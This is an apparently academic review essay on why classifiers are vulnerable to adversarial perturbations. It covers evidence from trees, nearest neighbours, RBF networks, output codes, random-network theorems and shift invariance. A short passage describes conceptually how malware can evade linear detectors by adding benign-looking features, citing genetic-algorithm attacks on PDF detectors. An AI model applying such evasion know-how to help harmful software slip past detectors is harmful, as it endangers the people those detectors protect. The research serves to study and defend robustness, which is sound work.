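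A different training objective can reverse the preference. Because FGSM is exact for a two-class linear model, Goodfellow and colleagues could write down adversarial training as a formula. It subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights from each example's score in favour of its correct class, and then minimises the usual loss. In the invented problem with non-negative weights, this worst-case score is

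w₁(1 − ε) + (w₂ + … + w₁₀,₀₀₁)(0.02 − ε).

At any budget between 0.02 and 1, increasing the first weight helps and increasing any of the weak weights hurts. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weak weights to zero without changing the form of the model.

Linear models cannot keep their scores constant when the input is perturbed, but the label changes only if the score changes sign. Here the sign stays the same until the strong value reaches zero. This conflicts with the paper's statement that linear models lack the capacity to resist adversarial perturbations.

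The invented data make it easy for a linear model to be robust, though, because one value separates the classes by a wide margin. Handwritten digits have no pixel like that. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25. A linear model can be robust if a robust linear rule exists for the data, but many datasets may not have one.

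### Nearest neighbours and decision trees

If the weakness required a final linear layer, classifiers without one should not have it. The simplest alternative is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights. It stores the training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. A common variant, k nearest neighbours, takes a majority vote among the closest k.

In the invented problem, a nearest-neighbour classifier that stores v and −v is no more robust than the linear classifier with weights v. An input x is closer to v than to −v exactly when v·x is positive, so the two classifiers have the same boundary and fail at the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.025. With more stored examples, the boundary has many pieces, but each is flat because its points are equally distant from two examples. The weakness comes from Euclidean distance, in which thousands of small differences can outweigh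 one large one.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier and a decision tree trained on MNIST. The nearest-neighbour classifier chooses the single nearest example, which gives an attacker no gradient to follow. They therefore replaced that choice with a smooth average that gives closer examples more weight, and applied FGSM to that version.

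A decision tree needs a different attack. The tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than some threshold, and each result leads to another test or to a leaf with a label. The attack starts at the leaf that an image reaches, looks for a nearby leaf with a different label, and changes the pixels tested along the way so that the image reaches that leaf instead. Papernot and colleagues found that this required changing a tiny share of the pixels. Measured by the sum of the absolute changes, the tree perturbations averaged 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for those made for the network, a linear classifier and a linear SVM.

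They then tested each perturbed image on the other models. The tree was the most vulnerable to transfer, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the images, depending on which model they had been made for. A convolutional network with an ordinary softmax final layer was the most resistant, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27%. These figures are the opposite of what the claim predicts, but they don't show that the network was robust, because a model can resist perturbations made for other models and still fail on those made for it. The low end of the network's range is also hard to interpret because the perturbations made for the tree were much smaller.

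The paper's broadest conclusion, that machine learning is vulnerable to such attacks whatever the model's structure, is based partly on attacks against two commercial services. The researchers, who could see only the labels each service returned, trained a substitute model with 800 queries. Perturbations made for the substitute fooled Amazon's service on 96.19% of digits and Google's on 88.94%. But Amazon's documentation described a linear classifier, and Google had not disclosed its method, so neither result shows that the conclusion holds for a model known to be nonlinear.

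Karpathy suspected that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, but he knew of no experiment that confirmed it. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) confirmed it experimentally in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. Their method finds the smallest perturbation that changes how an image is classified, which a gradient search is not guaranteed to find.

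An exact method is possible because the trees only test whether pixels are above or below certain thresholds. These thresholds divide each pixel's range into finitely many intervals, and the output stays constant as long as every pixel remains in its interval. Kantchelian and colleagues turned the choice of intervals into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only whole values. Each test in the trees has a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Constraints keep the answers consistent, so that a pixel below 0.2 also counts as below 0.5. Other constraints select exactly one leaf per tree and require the leaf values to add up to the wrong label. A standard solver then finds the solution closest to the original image. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete in general, so a method that is fast on every ensemble is very unlikely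 to exist, but the solver could handle their own ensembles.

One study compared seven models that distinguish 2s from 6s, using 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. Two were tree ensembles: a random forest of 80 trees, and 1,000 boosted trees, each added to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Their error rates on the clean test set were 0.20% and 0.25%, as low as any of the other models'. By all four measures of perturbation size (the number of pixels changed, the sum of the changes, ℓ2 and ℓ∞), the tree ensembles were the easiest to fool. Even two linear classifiers, which misclassified 1.5% of clean digits, needed larger perturbations.

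The comparison between trees and linear classifiers is fair, because the solver found the smallest perturbation exactly for both. A fully connected network and an SVM with a radial basis function kernel required gradient search and similar methods, which may have missed smaller perturbations. The advantage of those two models over the trees may therefore be smaller than it appears.

Kantchelian and colleagues cited this result as evidence against the linearity explanation. Boosted trees are extremely nonlinear, since their output changes only in jumps, yet they were more fragile than neural networks. The ensemble does add up the values of its active leaves, which is a kind of linear last step, but counting that as a linear final layer would extend the final-layer claim to almost any classifier. The claim would still not cover the single tree that Papernot and colleagues attacked, which returns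 the label in its leaf.

The model that was hardest to fool, an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, also counts against the claim, because its last step is linear. It measures the input's similarity to selected training images, which falls quickly with distance, and then takes a weighted sum of the similarities. The most and least robust models in these comparisons both ended by summing values, and the difference in robustness came from the values they summed. The evidence for the SVM's robustness is limited to gradient search on one pair of digits, though *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping* (2019) cites work by Fawzi and colleagues that also found such SVMs resistant.

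One of the two linear classifiers was also much easier to fool than the other. It had a penalty on the sum of its absolute weights, which drives most weights to zero, while the other had a penalty on the sum of their squares, which spreads the weight out. Kantchelian and colleagues attributed the difference to the first classifier's large weights on a few pixels. In the invented problem, concentrating the weight on one value helped against an ℓ∞ attacker, but only because that value separated the classes so well.

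Training can also make the same kind of model harder to fool by one measure and easier to fool by others. At each round of boosting, Kantchelian and colleagues added digits to the training data in which an attack had changed up to 28 pixels. The resulting trees were harder to fool than even the SVM when the attacker was limited in the number of pixels changed. On the other three measures, they were easier to fool than the original trees.

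### Networks with a different last step

Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers differ from neural networks in almost everything, so comparing them with neural networks can't isolate the effect of the final layer. Several researchers have instead used neural networks with a different final layer.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried RBF units, which respond only to inputs near a particular point, whereas a linear unit's response keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of its weights. They tested an RBF network with no hidden layers on MNIST digits perturbed by FGSM with a budget of 0.25. It misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, compared with 99.9% for the softmax classifier. Its average confidence was 1.2% on those mistakes and 60.6% on clean test digits.

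They described RBF networks as naturally immune, meaning that their confidence is low when they are fooled. The network was still vulnerable by the ordinary definition, since more than half of its labels were wrong. Low confidence lets a system reject suspicious inputs, but Goodfellow later called rejection an unsatisfying solution in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, because a spammer would gain from producing messages that the filter refuses to classify. The experiment also used only FGSM. An RBF unit has almost no slope far from its centre, so a one-step gradient attack may work badly there, and the paper reports no attack designed for this model.

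RBF units helped most clearly on pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 random inputs to several models and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

| Model | Errors on random noise | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax output | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per digit | 68% | 87.9% |
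| Softmax classifier | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | – |

Changing only the maxout network's output reduced its error rate by about 30 percentage points, although the network still computed its scores as weighted sums. The output step therefore affects how a model responds to inputs far from its training data. Adversarial examples are a different problem because they lie very close to real images.

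RBF units have low confidence on inputs far from their centre, which also makes them generalise poorly, since a digit that has moved or changed shape is far from the centre too. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to get around this with deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, but every model with enough quadratic nonlinearity to resist perturbations had high training error. The RBF result therefore shows a trade-off between accuracy and avoiding confident mistakes, and provides no evidence that changing the final layer of an accurate network makes it robust.

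Error-correcting output codes keep more of the ordinary network. The idea comes from data transmission, where a message can be recovered despite a few wrong bits if the valid codewords are far enough apart. Each class gets a codeword, the network predicts the bits separately, and the system chooses the class whose codeword best matches the predictions. If any two codewords differ in at least θ bits, decoding can correct up to (θ − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down, so a minimum distance of five allows for two errors.

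Verma and Swami proposed such codes as a defence in 2019. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), they reasoned that codewords further apart should force the attacker to use a larger perturbation, and that bits from an ensemble of models should be less likely to fail together. Their best CIFAR-10 model appeared to keep 57.4% accuracy under strong attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, roughly eight steps in pixel value.

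*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) found that much of this strength came from numerical rounding. The model's output stage took exponentials and then logarithms. In exact arithmetic, log(exp(y)) is y, but in 32-bit arithmetic exp(−200) rounds to zero, and the logarithm of zero gives the attacker no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues bypassed these steps and attacked the output bits directly. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) reports that this attack cut accuracy to below 5% with the same budget.

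The result also shows a weakness in the analogy with transmission. A noisy channel flips bits without regard to the message, so many simultaneous errors are unlikely. But an attacker chooses one perturbation to flip as many bits as possible, and every bit depends on the same image. Separate models may make this harder, but a large distance between codewords does not by itself guarantee that the attacker has to change the image much. Researchers are still pursuing the approach. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025), for instance, proposes learning the codewords.

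Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours method departs further from the final layer. It runs an image through a trained network and, at each layer, finds the training images with the most similar features. It uses the labels of these neighbours to classify the image and to compute a credibility score, which is low when the neighbours disagree more than they do for ordinary images. A perturbed image should then be detectable because it has the wrong neighbours in some layers.

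In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) built an attack for this design. A training image either counts as a neighbour or does not, so slightly changing the input usually doesn't change which images count, and the gradient is zero. They replaced this cut-off with a smooth curve that gives partial votes near the edge of the neighbourhood. Gradient descent could then move the input's features towards those of selected training images from another class. They tested the attack on MNIST, with 75 neighbours per layer in the deep version, and also attacked a plain nearest-neighbour classifier that compares raw pixels.

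| Attack | Plain: accuracy | Plain: average ℓ2 length | Deep: accuracy | Deep: average ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.74% | – | 98.83% | – |
| Step towards another class's average image | 5.89% | 8.6 | 13.13% | 4.4 |
| Gradient attack, ℓ2 | 9.89% | 6.6 | 0% | 2.2 |
| Gradient attack, ℓ∞ | 85.14% | 5.3 | 17.44% | 3.5 |

The ℓ∞ budget for the deep version was 0.2. With the same budget, an adaptive attack by the method's inventors had previously left that version with 88.91% accuracy, so most of the apparent robustness came from the weakness of that earlier attack.

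The most informative comparison is between the two nearest-neighbour classifiers, one of which compares pixels and the other features from a trained network. Under the ℓ2 attack, the feature-based classifier failed completely at an average perturbation length of 2.2, a third of the length at which the pixel-based one did. Spread over 784 pixels, 2.2 is a root mean square change of about 0.08, in the same range as the changes that fooled the MNIST networks of Szegedy and colleagues. Replacing the final layer therefore did not remove the fragility, which most likely comes from the learned features.

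These results call for some caution because the search may have been less effective on the plain classifier. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) presented an attack that succeeded more often than the 2019 search and with smaller changes, though they noted that it could not rule out even smaller ones. Some of the altered digits in the 2019 paper had also changed enough that a person might read them differently, such as a 4 with its top closed to resemble a 9. For the deep version, a credibility threshold low enough to accept most clean digits also accepted many perturbed ones.

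Making the rest of the network more nonlinear has not been a reliable alternative. Tramèr and colleagues also tested k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. Small changes to the input can abruptly change which outputs are kept, so the loss surface is full of small plateaus and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradient nearby. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the original evaluation reported 13.1% accuracy after standard training and 50.0% after adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the plateaus by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, and their attack reduced the two figures to 0% and 0.16%.

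### Sound, words and programs

The argument from weighted sums applies fairly directly to sound, because a recording is a long list of numbers that an attacker can change slightly. One second of speech at a common sampling rate has 16,000 values. If a linear score gives them weights of similar size, the worst perturbation changes the score about 126 times as much as random noise of the same size. Tanay and Griffin's objection also applies, since neighbouring sound values resemble each other and the original score may also grow with the length of the recording. Speech recognition differs in that its output is a sequence of letters or words, so an attacker who wants a particular sentence has to control many decisions at once.

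Text does not allow small numerical changes. A network for text usually replaces each word with a list of numbers from a table, and a small step away from one word's numbers will normally not arrive at another word. A small change therefore means replacing a few words or letters while keeping the meaning. For example, a hypothetical classifier adds up a weight for each word of a film review and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. In "A slow start but the ending is superb", if "slow" has a weight of −1.0, "superb" has 1.8, and the other words have zero, the total is 0.8. If "magnificent" was rarer in the training data and has a weight of only 0.6, replacing "superb" with it lowers the total to −0.4. The classifier now calls the review negative, although a reader would notice no change in opinion.

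The linear classifier in this example fails because a few words have a lot of weight, as with the concentrated classifier in the last row of the table for the invented 10,001-value problem. The failure has little to do with many small effects adding up, because an attacker who may replace three words can change the score by at most the sum of the three most damaging replacements, however long the text is. Success rates for text also depend heavily on who or what decides that the meaning has stayed the same, so they are hard to compare with results for a numerical budget.

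Malware detectors raise another difficulty. Many use yes-or-no features, such as whether a phone app asks for permission to send text messages. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the ℓ∞ norm is useless for such features, because any change has size 1, and that the other usual norms reduce to counting the changes. The altered program must also still run and cause harm. Adding an unused permission is easy, but removing the code that sends the messages may defeat the attacker's purpose.

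Suppose a linear detector gives a harmful program a score of 3.0 and flags anything above zero. If seven features typical of harmless programs each have a weight of −0.5, adding all seven lowers the score to −0.5 and the program passes. But an attacker who can only add features cannot lower the score if the detector has no negative weights, so that detector is immune to this attacker even though it is linear. It may be less accurate, because it cannot use signs that a program is harmless.

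Kantchelian and colleagues cite an attack on real detectors by Xu and colleagues, who used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters files and keeps the most promising versions, to find malicious PDF files that evade detection. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) says that many attacks in this field rely on transfer from a substitute model, so the attacker need not know how the detector works. Following Ilyas and colleagues, the survey attributes transfer to the data and says it happens regardless of the classifier's architecture. That is a reasonable claim about whether transfer occurs, but not about how often, since rates ranged from 0.82% to 89.29% in the experiments of Papernot and colleagues. Large language models, which also use a linear layer to score each possible next word, can fail on deliberately altered text too.

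The experiments on decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and output codes all used handwritten digits or small photographs. They show that the weakness extends across types of model, but not how severe it is for speech, text or programs, where even what counts as a small change is different.

A classifier is vulnerable when its answer depends on features that an attacker can change enough within the perturbation budget to alter that answer. This is true whether the final step is a weighted sum, a vote among neighbours or a path through a decision tree. Convolutional and fully connected networks usually have the same kind of final layer, so any difference in their robustness must come mainly from the features that the earlier layers compute and how strongly those features respond to small changes in the input.

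## How sensitive each architecture is before training

Before training, a network's weights are random. It cannot classify anything yet, but its class scores already change when the input changes, and how much they change depends only on the architecture and the scale of the weights. Mathematicians can calculate or bound this sensitivity for whole families of networks, so this is the only setting where the effect of architecture can be completely separated from the effect of training.

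### The gradient of an untrained network

Most networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. For these networks, engineers usually draw each weight at random with mean zero and variance 2/k, where k is the number of inputs to the unit. The factor of 2 makes up for the half of the units that ReLU sets to zero, so signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) works out what this rule implies for the input gradient.

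An input value affects a class score along many paths, each passing through one unit per layer. Its entry in the input gradient is a sum over the paths whose units are all active, and each path contributes the product of its weights. The weights have random signs, so when the sum is squared, the cross terms between different paths average to zero. The average squared entry is therefore the number of active paths times the product of the weight variances along a path. The table gives this value for a 28 × 28 image and two networks with one hidden layer. The final layer's weights have variance 1/k because no ReLU follows them.

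| | Fully connected, 1,000 hidden units | Convolutional, 32 filters of 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units that one pixel reaches | 1,000 | 288 |
| Share of them active | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Variance of a first-layer weight | 2/784 | 2/9 |
| Variance of a final weight | 1/1,000 | 1/25,088 |
| Average squared gradient entry (the product) | 1/784 | 1/784 |

A pixel has fewer paths through the convolutional network than through the fully connected one, but the first-layer weights on those paths are larger, and the two effects cancel exactly. Weight sharing doesn't change this, because two different paths from the same pixel use different filter weights where they split.

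Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the general case using a random walk that starts at a class score and moves backwards through the network, choosing one of the current unit's inputs with equal probability at each step. The walk must end at some input value, so the probabilities of ending at each one add up to 1. Each probability equals the average squared gradient entry for that input value. In a fully connected network with d input values, every endpoint is equally likely, so each squared entry averages 1/d. The same holds for a convolutional network, apart from small effects at the edges of the image. It also holds with strided convolutions, which compute outputs only at every second or third position.

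A typical gradient entry is therefore about 1/√d in both designs. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker can change a class score, to first order, by ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm (the sum of its absolute entries), which is about d · 1/√d = √d. For an MNIST digit, d is 784 and √d is 28. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. With ε = 8/255, the first-order change is about 0.9 for the digit and 12 for the photograph. The scores are typically no larger than 1 when the input values lie between 0 and 1, so these changes can easily reorder the classes. The figure of 12 is accurate only if the slope stays the same across the whole perturbation, which is not proved here.

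The gradient's ℓ2 length, however, is √(d · 1/d) = 1 at every image size, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 changes a score by about 0.5 for both the digit and the photograph. The change in score grows with d again if the budget allows the same change per input value at every image size. A change of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of 0.9 for the digit and 12 for the photograph, the same numbers as before. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues scale their budgets this way, so they conclude that vulnerability grows as √d in every norm.

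In their linear argument, Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that sensitivity would grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d, because they assumed the average weight stayed fixed as d increased. Under the usual initialization rule, the weights shrink as d increases, so sensitivity grows only as √d.

This growth survived training in experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at every size. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on size, but the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grew linearly with √d, and the networks trained on larger images were easier to fool with PGD perturbations of at most a fifth of one 8-bit step. Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on size, but clean accuracy began to fall at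 about the same training strength.

This is the opposite of what Tanay and Griffin found with a linear SVM on enlarged digits, although neither experiment added information to the images. A likely explanation is that copies of a pixel are always equal in the training data, so ordinary training does little to remove random differences between their weights. An attacker can exploit those differences by changing the copies separately. An SVM penalises large weights, which pushes the weights on the copies towards equality.

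### Average pooling is an exception

Average pooling violates an assumption behind the calculation. Random weights on *a* inputs have a typical size of about 1/√*a*, but averaging *a* values gives each one a weight of exactly 1/*a*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that non-overlapping average pooling over groups of *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ values divides the gradient by √(*a*₁*a*₂…*a*ₙ), so three rounds of 2 × 2 average pooling divide it by eight. If average pooling alone reduces each map to a single number, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient does not grow with image size.

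They infer that such a network would be completely robust. That conclusion is too strong, because a gradient that does not grow with d can still be large enough for an attack to succeed. Also, a smaller gradient improves robustness only if the differences between the class scores do not shrink in the same proportion.

To test the prediction, they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Each network had six convolutions, with a step after every second one that halved the width and height of the feature maps. This step was average pooling, max pooling or a stride, with 20 networks of each kind. Clean accuracy was nearly the same for all three. The networks with average pooling were harder to fool than the others, but by less than predicted. Training made their gradients about ten times larger, which did not happen in the networks with strides. Training therefore undid much of the protection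 that the architecture provided at initialisation.

### From a steep slope to a changed label

A large gradient does not guarantee that an adversarial example exists, because the slope may flatten before the label changes. A series of theorems rules out this flattening for random networks with a single output, whose sign gives the class.

The model for all of these architectures is a linear function w·x of d inputs, with random weights of variance 1/d. Its output is typically about ‖x‖/√d, and its gradient w has length about 1, so a step of about ‖x‖/√d along the gradient is enough to change the sign. That step is 3.6% of the length of the input for d = 784 and 0.26% for d = 150,528. A deep network has adversarial examples at a similar distance if its gradient hardly changes over a step that short.

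Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this, up to logarithmic factors, for fully connected networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues (2021) removed the narrowing condition for two-layer networks and allowed widths almost exponential in d. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths by showing that these networks are very close to linear around a given input. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed many other activation functions. Their proof requires near-linearity only along the gradient.

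Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that networks are nearly linear across a perturbation, and Bartlett and colleagues proved this for random networks of moderate depth. The depth has to be limited because they also proved that some very deep random networks have an almost constant output. These networks have no nearby adversarial examples, but they also cannot tell inputs apart.

### Rotating the channels of a convolutional network

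These theorems all concern fully connected networks. Daniely and Shacham conjectured that convolutional networks behave the same way, and Daniely (2025) proved a version of this in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*.

The input is a matrix X with a row for each of d channels and a column for each of n positions. The first layer is a convolution with random weights whose distribution does not change under rotation, such as independent Gaussian weights of equal variance. In the first of two theorems, d is even and every layer uses an odd nonlinear function, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as the hyperbolic tangent. The later layers can be of any number, width and type, provided their weights are independent of the first layer's.

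Let ‖X‖ be the ℓ2 length of all the entries together, and let ‖X‖ₛₚ be the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For any positive number τ, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), either the network's output at X is exactly zero or there is an input with a different sign within an ℓ2 distance of

τ · ‖X‖ₛₚ / √(d − 2).

The proof applies the same rotation to the d channel values at every position. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the filters the other way, and the rotated filters are just as likely as the original ones. A random network applied to a fixed input therefore behaves like a fixed network applied to a randomly rotated input. So it is enough to show that most rotations of X lie close to an input where the network's output changes sign.

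Because the nonlinear functions are odd, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Reversing the input's sign is a rotation when d is even, so equal shares of the rotations give positive and negative outputs. An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on how much a set grows when everything within a certain distance of it is added. In high dimensions, it implies that nearly every rotation lies within a distance of order 1/√d of any set that contains half of them, much as nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator. Most rotations are therefore close to some that give a positive output and some that give a negative one. Changing the rotation by a distance r moves the input by at most r · ‖X‖ₛₚ, which gives the bound.

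The second theorem covers ReLU, which is not an odd function. It requires a fixed number of convolutional layers with Gaussian weights, a last layer without ReLU, channel vectors of equal length, and numbers of channels that grow faster than the logarithm of nd. The two signs may no longer be equally common, but Daniely shows that each very probably occurs on at least 1/log d of the rotations. As a result, τ has to be larger by a factor of about log d for the same confidence. Neither theorem gives a method for finding the perturbation, whereas the fully connected results show that following the gradient works.

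In these bounds, d is the number of channels at each position, not the total number of input values as before, so d is 3 for a colour photograph. Setting aside the requirement that d be even, τ must exceed 4.7 for the guaranteed probability to be above zero. Since ‖X‖ₛₚ is at least ‖X‖/√3, the bound is then at least 2.7 · ‖X‖. But the network's output always has the opposite sign at the negated image −X, which is only 2 · ‖X‖ away. The theorem therefore adds nothing for a three-channel image with ordinary overlapping filters.

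The result is more informative if the filters do not overlap. Each patch of the image can then count as one position, with all its pixel values as channels. This is impossible with overlapping filters, because rotating the values in one patch would also change part of the next patch. Cutting a 224 × 224 colour image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives n = 196 positions with d = 768 values each. For a probability of 95%, τ must be about 10.9, which makes the first theorem's bound 0.39 · ‖X‖ₛₚ.

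The strength of this guarantee depends on the image. If the values look like independent random noise with mean zero, ‖X‖ₛₚ is about 0.11 · ‖X‖, and an input that gives an output of the opposite sign exists within 4.2% of the length of X. If all the patches are nearly identical, ‖X‖ₛₚ is almost equal to ‖X‖, and the bound rises to 39%. For inputs whose root mean square value is half the pixel range, these distances correspond to root mean square changes of about 5 steps in pixel value, which is hard to see, and 50 steps, which is obvious. Neighbouring patches of a photograph usually resemble each other, so real images should lie between the two cases. A much closer adversarial example may still exist for images with similar patches, so the weaker bound does not mean that they are safer.

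### How much a layer can stretch a change

An upper limit on how much a perturbation can change the scores would guarantee robustness. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by at least m, and each of these differences has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm. Then no perturbation with ℓ2 norm less than m/L can change the predicted label.

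The constants of successive layers multiply, and ReLU never increases a distance, so the product of the constants is a valid limit for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues' bounds for AlexNet multiply to almost 800,000. The three fully connected layers contribute a factor of about 50 and the five convolutional layers about 16,000. Taken at face value, this limit would allow a perturbation of length 0.5 to move the scores by almost 400,000.

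Such products are too large partly because one layer may shrink a direction that the previous layer stretched. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second input by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers leave every input unchanged.

Even a network's exact Lipschitz constant can be misleading, because it is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. The small one-input network in the previous section has outputs of ±1 for its two classes and a steepest slope of 10, so the guarantee covers only input changes smaller than 0.1, although the output doesn't change sign until the input has moved by 1. A large upper bound on the constant is therefore not evidence that a network is vulnerable.

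Better bounds start with the exact Lipschitz constant of each layer. For a linear layer in the ℓ2 norm, this is the largest singular value of its matrix. The singular values are the factors by which the layer stretches a set of perpendicular input directions that remain perpendicular in the output. For a convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 map, the full matrix has 65,536 rows and columns. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) describes the direct calculation as computationally prohibitive even with few channels.

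*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) provided an exact shortcut that takes two lines of code. If the filter wraps around at the edges, a convolution turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency, so each frequency can be handled separately. Applied with wrap-around to a signal of four values, the filter (1, 2, −1) from the first section turns the constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 2, 2, 2), a stretch of 2. It turns the wave (1, 0, −1, 0) into (2, −2, −2, 2), a stretch of about 2.83. The four singular values are 2, 2, 2.83 and 2.83, so no change to the input can grow by more than a factor of 2.83. With many channels, each frequency has a small matrix instead of a single number. The layer with 64 channels then needs 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64 rather than one enormous matrix, which takes little enough computation for engineers to control the singular values during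 training.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, used the same separation by frequency to prove a stronger theorem about vulnerability. They showed that the singular values of a random convolution very probably stay below a fixed constant, however many positions the input has. This limits how quickly the network's gradient can change near an input, so the slope lasts long enough for a single gradient step to change the output's sign with probability at least 95%. For inputs with few values near zero, the step has a length of order ‖x‖/√N, where N is the number of input values (positions times channels). This matches the distance for fully connected networks and is essentially the shortest possible.

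The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, filters that wrap around at the edges of the input, and a smooth nonlinear activation function, which excludes ReLU but includes smooth approximations to it. Every layer, including the input, must have enough channels, and the number of channels must not rise much from one layer to the next. A network that turns three colour channels into 64 feature channels does not meet these conditions.

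Experiments suggest that the pattern also holds for networks that no theorem covers. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports attacks on untrained convolutional networks, including a version of LeNet, using 200 random networks per input size and ten random inputs per network. For a simple convolutional network, the median distance to the closest adversarial example, relative to the norm of the input, was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of input values. This held for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

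### From random weights to trained ones

These results make it unlikely that convolution gives a network any general protection before training starts. They are much weaker evidence about trained networks. A random network has not yet learned to classify anything, so a change in the sign of its output close to an input is not yet an error. The theorems also hold for most random weights, while training searches for unusual ones, so a property shared by 99% of random networks could be absent from every network that classifies photographs well.

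Some direct evidence suggests that fully connected networks stay fragile after training. Daniely and Shacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits, with every image scaled to length √d = 28. For most of 1,000 examples, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved that certain trained two-layer networks are not robust, but Montanari and Wu note that the result covers training sets of at most about √d examples, which would be 28 for MNIST, whose actual training set has 60,000. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear, as random ones are.

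Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as their convolutional networks trained, the gradients became smaller on the training images but larger on the test images, and the gap widened in proportion to √d. They suggest that, away from the training images, networks tend to return to the gradients they had at initialisation. If so, the calculation for random weights would remain relevant to new images, which are the ones an attacker is interested in. But they trained only convolutional networks in these experiments, so the results do not show whether fully connected networks, which start with gradients of the same size, also have gradients of the same size after training.

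## How shift invariance can lower robustness

Convolution gives a network with random weights no general protection, but training could still make the two architectures differ in robustness. One possible cause is shift invariance, which is not built into fully connected networks. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, argue that it can bring adversarial examples closer to the original image, even though it makes a network ignore changes in an object's position. They support this with a worked example, two theorems and direct comparisons of the two architectures. Their shifts are circular, so pixels that leave the image at one edge come back in at the opposite edge.

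### One white dot against one black dot

The training set has two mid-grey images, each with one dot in the same place, white in the first image and black in the second. If grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, the first image is the list (1, 0, 0, …, 0) with d values, and the second is (−1, 0, 0, …, 0).

A linear classifier without a constant term labels an image "white dot" when w·x is positive. The weights (1, 0, 0, …, 0) put its boundary as far as possible from both images. To change the label of the first image, an attacker has to erase the dot, a change of ℓ2 length 1. The result is a plain grey image that belongs to neither class, so it hardly counts as an adversarial example.

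Suppose the classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot is. A white dot at position i has the score wᵢ, so every weight must be positive. An image's distance to the boundary is its score divided by the length of w, so a dot at the position with the smallest weight is the easiest to attack. Equal weights are therefore best. But a classifier with equal weights adds up the pixels, so it can use only the average brightness. With weights of 1/√d, w has length 1, and the white dot's score and distance to the boundary are both 1/√d.

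| Image size | Values (d) | Distance, dot in one place | Distance, dot anywhere | Change to each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 1 | 1/28 ≈ 0.036 | 1/784 |
| 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 1 | 1/224 ≈ 0.0045 | 1/50,176 |

The attacker darkens every pixel by 1/d, which brings the sum to zero and leaves the dot almost as white as before. In the smaller image, this change is about a sixth of one 8-bit step per pixel. The two distances differ even more in the ℓ∞ norm, where they are 1 and 1/d.

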